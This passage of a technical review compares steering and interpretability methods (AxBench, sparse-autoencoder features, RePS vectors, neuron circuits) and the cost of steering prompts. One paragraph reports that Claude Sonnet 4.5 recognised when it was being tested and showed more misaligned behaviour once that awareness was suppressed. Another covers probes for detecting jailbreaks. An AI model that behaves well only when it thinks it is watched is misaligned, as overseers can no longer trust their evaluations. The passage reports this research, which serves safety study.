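The choice of layer makes a large difference. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31, and DiffMean scored 0.322 and 0.158. Prompting doesn't depend on a layer, and its scores on the two sets of concepts differed by only 0.003, so the concepts are unlikely to explain these drops. With only two layers per model, AxBench can't show how well a method would do at its best layer. Wu and colleagues also chose the training settings by detection performance alone. Since detection and steering performance are only weakly related, other settings might have given some methods better steering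 scores.

AxBench steers the instruction-tuned 2B model using SAEs trained on its base version. This mismatch looks less serious, because the SAEs steered equally badly on the 9B model, which didn't have it. They averaged about 0.165 on both models.

Using automatic labels as concepts affects SAEs far more than the other methods. SAEs also get no credit for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, because every test starts from a concept that already has a description. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' low scores to poor labels. The rise to 0.917 suggests that labels were most of the problem in detection. The evidence is less clear for steering, because choosing features by AUROC avoids the bad labels but selects the best detectors, and the probe's results show how badly a good detector can steer. The steering score of 0.157 therefore does not settle whether the same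 SAEs contain other features that would steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later got much better results from SAEs in *Steering LLMs?* by selecting and labelling the features differently.

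## Replications, rebuttals and better steering methods since AxBench

AxBench matched SAE features to concepts using the features' automatic labels. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that users had attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, which covered subjects from cooking to law. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and treated a high share as a prediction that the post had a particular tag. They compared these predictions with the real tags, discarded rare tags as well as features that had almost no effect on the output, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag from each forum.

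They then steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B by clamping one feature at a time, which means holding it at a fixed high value on every token. When they clamped a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned against excessive drinking. When they clamped one for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. The Beijing answer scored zero because it ignored the instruction.

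Jørgensen and Hansen plot their average scores but don't give the numbers. On several forums, the averages are about level with AxBench's LoRA scores for the same model, which were 0.602 and 0.580 at the two layers AxBench used. The SAEs in AxBench scored only 0.191 and 0.140. Prompting, which scored 1.075 and 1.072 in AxBench, stayed ahead and scored even higher with the Stack Exchange tags.

AxBench fixed its 500 concepts before testing whether the SAEs had good features for them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching pairs of tags and features, so their averages exclude tags without a suitable feature. Their tags are also simpler than many automatic labels, which probably explains why prompting improved too. Their scores measure how well SAEs steer towards concepts they represent well, but not how often an SAE will have a usable feature for a concept someone else has chosen.

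As a control, they tested a hundred randomly chosen features with their original labels. These scored about as low as in AxBench, so the new set-up alone does not explain the improvement. Features from their pipeline also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so better selection helped as well as better labels. But when they tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different public collection of SAEs, they could not steer the model well.

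AxBench chose a steering factor for each concept, so Jørgensen and Hansen are mistaken when they criticize it for using a single factor for all features. The actual difference is smaller. AxBench based each choice on five instructions, while Jørgensen and Hansen used fifteen, which makes a poor choice less likely.

They also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection has some force when the aim is to check a feature's label, since a feature can have the effect its label describes and still steer worse than a prompt. In that case, it is better to compare the feature with other features. Jørgensen and Hansen call clamping a form of controlled damage to the model, and expect SAEs to be more useful in research than in products.

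### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model write certain words. They first use the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector should promote most. Then they run the model on the words "In my experience," with the feature turned up, and look at the highest-ranked of these tokens. If its probability is *p* and its rank is *r* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, the feature's output score is the change in the following quantity:

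$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

One feature at layer 8 is strongly active on the word "primary" but has an output score close to zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it enough, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a feature at layer 22 that had an output score of 0.81 produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored highly on both responding to their words and producing them.

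On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, keeping only SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues call this a two- to threefold improvement, based on AxBench's published scores. In their own rerun, the unfiltered features scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter raised the scores by 86% and 21%. They attribute the higher unfiltered scores to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. The unfiltered score at layer 31 was nearly three times AxBench's published figure, which is a reason not to read much into AxBench's smaller differences. It was also well above AxBench's score for DiffMean at that layer (0.158), although DiffMean might also have improved in a rerun.

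The filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, while AxBench's other methods were evaluated on all 500. But the test needs only one run of the model and no labelled examples, so a user can easily find out whether a feature is worth trying. The output score may not be essential. Jørgensen and Hansen used it as one of their filters, and their results got only slightly worse without it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, and that features pointing in a similar direction to a probe often steer about as well.

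Steering with SAE features has beaten prompting in at least one task. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) had models write a question about a given topic and steered them towards one of seven types, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. The method compares how often each SAE feature is active on different types of question, then combines many features into one vector meant to bring these frequencies closer to those of the desired type. On Gemma-2-9B, this worked better than an instruction in the prompt for five of the seven types. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because Morise used at least 10,000 example questions per type and reported the best result over a range of steering strengths. But it still shows that prompting can lose to steering when the target is narrow and there is plenty of data.

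### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind trained the SAEs that AxBench tested. In March 2025 its interpretability team published disappointing results with SAEs on a different task, detecting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on requests that included some jailbreaks and tested them on other jailbreaks. They had expected a detector built from a few SAE features to work well on new jailbreaks, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

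Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction rather than the original activations also scored 0.048 lower in AUROC on the new data, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

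SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data: only the harmless examples contained questions. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a separate study of detection, found such flaws with simpler methods too, and got no consistent benefit from adding SAEs to other detectors. Smith and colleagues cited that study and AxBench among their reasons for giving SAE research a lower priority. They were worried that SAEs had so rarely beaten a simple method on a task people cared about, though they did not regard any single negative result as decisive.

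*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. This suggests that reconstruction error is a poor measure of whether an SAE has found the true features.

At the end of 2025 the Google DeepMind team applied the same reasoning to interpretability as a whole in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards concrete tasks that can show whether a method works. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods and develop new ones only when those fail. This is close to Wu's rule, except that the team counts steering vectors among the simple methods, alongside prompting and probes.

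Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team still values SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

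### Training a vector on pairs of answers

Wu's group responded to AxBench's results by changing how it trained steering vectors. Wu and Qinan Yu were equal first authors of *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). They and their colleagues suspected that earlier steering methods lagged behind because their training ignored preferences. Developers train chat models partly on pairs of answers, one better than the other, whereas ReFT-r1 was trained only to make the example answers more likely.

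Each training example consists of an instruction **x**, an ordinary answer **y** and an answer **y**ᶜ that includes the concept. RePS adjusts the vector **w** in two ways at once. Adding **w** to the activations should make the model prefer **y**ᶜ, and removing **w** from them should make it prefer **y**. The removal works as follows:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w})}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

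If *p*₊ is the probability that the model gives an answer with **w** added, and *p*₋ the probability with **w** removed, the two preferences are:

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|\mathbf{y}^{c}|}\log p_{+}(\mathbf{y}^{c}\mid\mathbf{x}) - \frac{1}{|\mathbf{y}|}\log p_{+}(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})$$

$$\Delta^{-} = \frac{\beta^{-}}{|\mathbf{y}|}\log p_{-}(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) - \frac{1}{|\mathbf{y}^{c}|}\log p_{-}(\mathbf{y}^{c}\mid\mathbf{x})$$

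Dividing by the length of each answer stops longer answers from counting as less likely just because they have more tokens. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over the examples, where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$$

The weight β⁺ is the log-probability of **y** minus that of **y**ᶜ under the unedited model, with a minimum of 1. Training therefore pushes harder towards **y**ᶜ when the concept is out of place, as when an answer about programming mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. β⁻ does the same for the ordinary answer. An earlier preference method, BiPO, rewards changes relative to the unedited model, and Wu and colleagues think this holds back such unusual behaviour.

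The table compares steering scores for prompting, a single vector trained with the ordinary objective, a single vector trained with RePS, and the best of the three RePS versions (single vector, LoRA and LoReFT).

| Model and concept set | Prompting | Vector, ordinary objective | Vector, RePS | Best RePS version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.805 |
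| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.269 |

RePS beats prompting on the smallest model, but prompting scores higher on all the larger ones. On the 27B model, the RePS vector reaches 82% of prompting's score. Scores are higher on the two Gemma-3 models, but Wu and colleagues tested those models on a different set of 100 concepts and allowed much longer answers, so the higher scores aren't evidence that steering improves with size.

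The new objective also accounts for only part of the progress. In AxBench, a vector trained with the ordinary objective scored just 0.024 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. In the RePS experiments, the same kind of vector scored 0.788 with the same objective, after Wu and colleagues searched more widely for good training settings and varied the steering factor during training. RePS then raised the score to 0.892, and on the 27B model it added only 0.041. Some of the weakness that AxBench found in simple vectors therefore came from how they were trained. More elaborate versions still perform poorly on large models. With RePS, LoReFT scored only 0.436 on the 27B model.

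Prompting is again better at keeping a concept out of the output under normal conditions, but RePS vectors are generally more robust when users try to override the instruction.

### What a steering prompt costs

Wu's case against calling vectors efficient rests on formulas for memory and computation in *On representation steering*. While a model generates text, it stores a key and a value, two lists of numbers, for every token at every layer. A steering prompt of *x* tokens in a context of *C* tokens therefore takes up *x*/*C* of this cache. For a steering vector, the post compares the vector's *H* numbers with the size of the whole cache:

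$$\frac{H}{C \cdot L \cdot (d_k + d_v)}$$

*L* is the number of layers, and *d*ₖ and *d*ᵥ are the lengths of the key and the value. Wu's example is a model with seven billion parameters, where *H* is 4,096, *L* is 32, and *d*ₖ and *d*ᵥ are 64. In a context of 4,096 tokens, the vector uses 0.024% as much memory as the cache, the same as one prompt token. A 100-token prompt uses 2.4%.

A prompt also makes each new token more expensive to generate, because the model has to attend to the prompt's tokens as well. The post gives this formula for the extra computation:

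$$\frac{x\,(2d_k + d_v)}{4H^2 + C\,(2d_k + d_v)}$$

The post's formulas, its table and its closing sentence give different results. The table below compares the formulas' results with the post's figures for computation.

| Steering prompt | Whole context | Share of cache, by formula | Extra computation, by formula | Extra computation, in the post's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 2.4% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
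| 400 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 9.8% | 0.11% | 0.24% |
| 100 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.016% |
| 400 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 2.4% | 0.11% | 0.06% |

By the post's formula, the extra computation hardly depends on context length, because 4*H*² makes up at least 95% of the denominator. But in the post's table, it falls steeply as the context grows. The closing sentence is even less consistent with the formula. It puts the overhead of a prompt of 50 to 400 tokens below 0.06% for both computation and cache once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, but the formula gives a cache share between 1.2% and 9.8% at 4,096 tokens.

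In the example, the key and the value also have 64 numbers each, which is typical of a single attention head, but a model of this size has dozens of heads. Counting them all would leave the prompt's share of the cache unchanged, increase the extra computation, and make the vector's relative memory use even smaller.

Wu is right that a short prompt adds little memory or computation to a long conversation, but a steering vector uses less of both. When the steering prompt is long and the context is a few thousand tokens, a vector can save almost a tenth of the cache, which may matter to a company serving many users at once.

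### Do neurons serve as well as learned features?

A model's own neurons are a simple alternative to SAE features, and Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of them nearly suffice for subject–verb agreement. They measured the model's preference for the right verb, *m*, as the difference between the scores the model gives to the right and wrong forms. For a set of neurons *C*, called a circuit, they calculated:

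$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*m*(*M*) is the preference of the whole model, *m*(∅) the preference with all units set to their averages, and *m*(*C*) the preference with all units outside the circuit set to their averages. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone preserves the full preference. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's units to their averages. If the preference then disappears, the circuit contains everything that matters for the task. The 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests.

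Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of the four templates, and tested them on 40 new pairs. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. Such pairs are hard to construct for most behaviours, so they also chose neurons without using pairs, and again needed far fewer neurons than units of other kinds. Further experiments on two Gemma models gave similar results.

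Arora and colleagues then turned to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Earlier work had traced these steps in another model using learned features. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large estimated contribution and picked out 23 whose automatic labels seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Intervening on the "state" group did not change the top answer.

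They picked the neurons by hand and chose a factor for each group, so this experiment illustrates the method better than it tests it. Their test of one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset is more convincing. Changing that neuron's activation alone made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. In the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL, by contrast, changing a single neuron never changed the answer.

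The study did not run SAEs on the questions about capitals. Arora and colleagues ask anyone proposing a new way to learn features to include neurons as a baseline. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.
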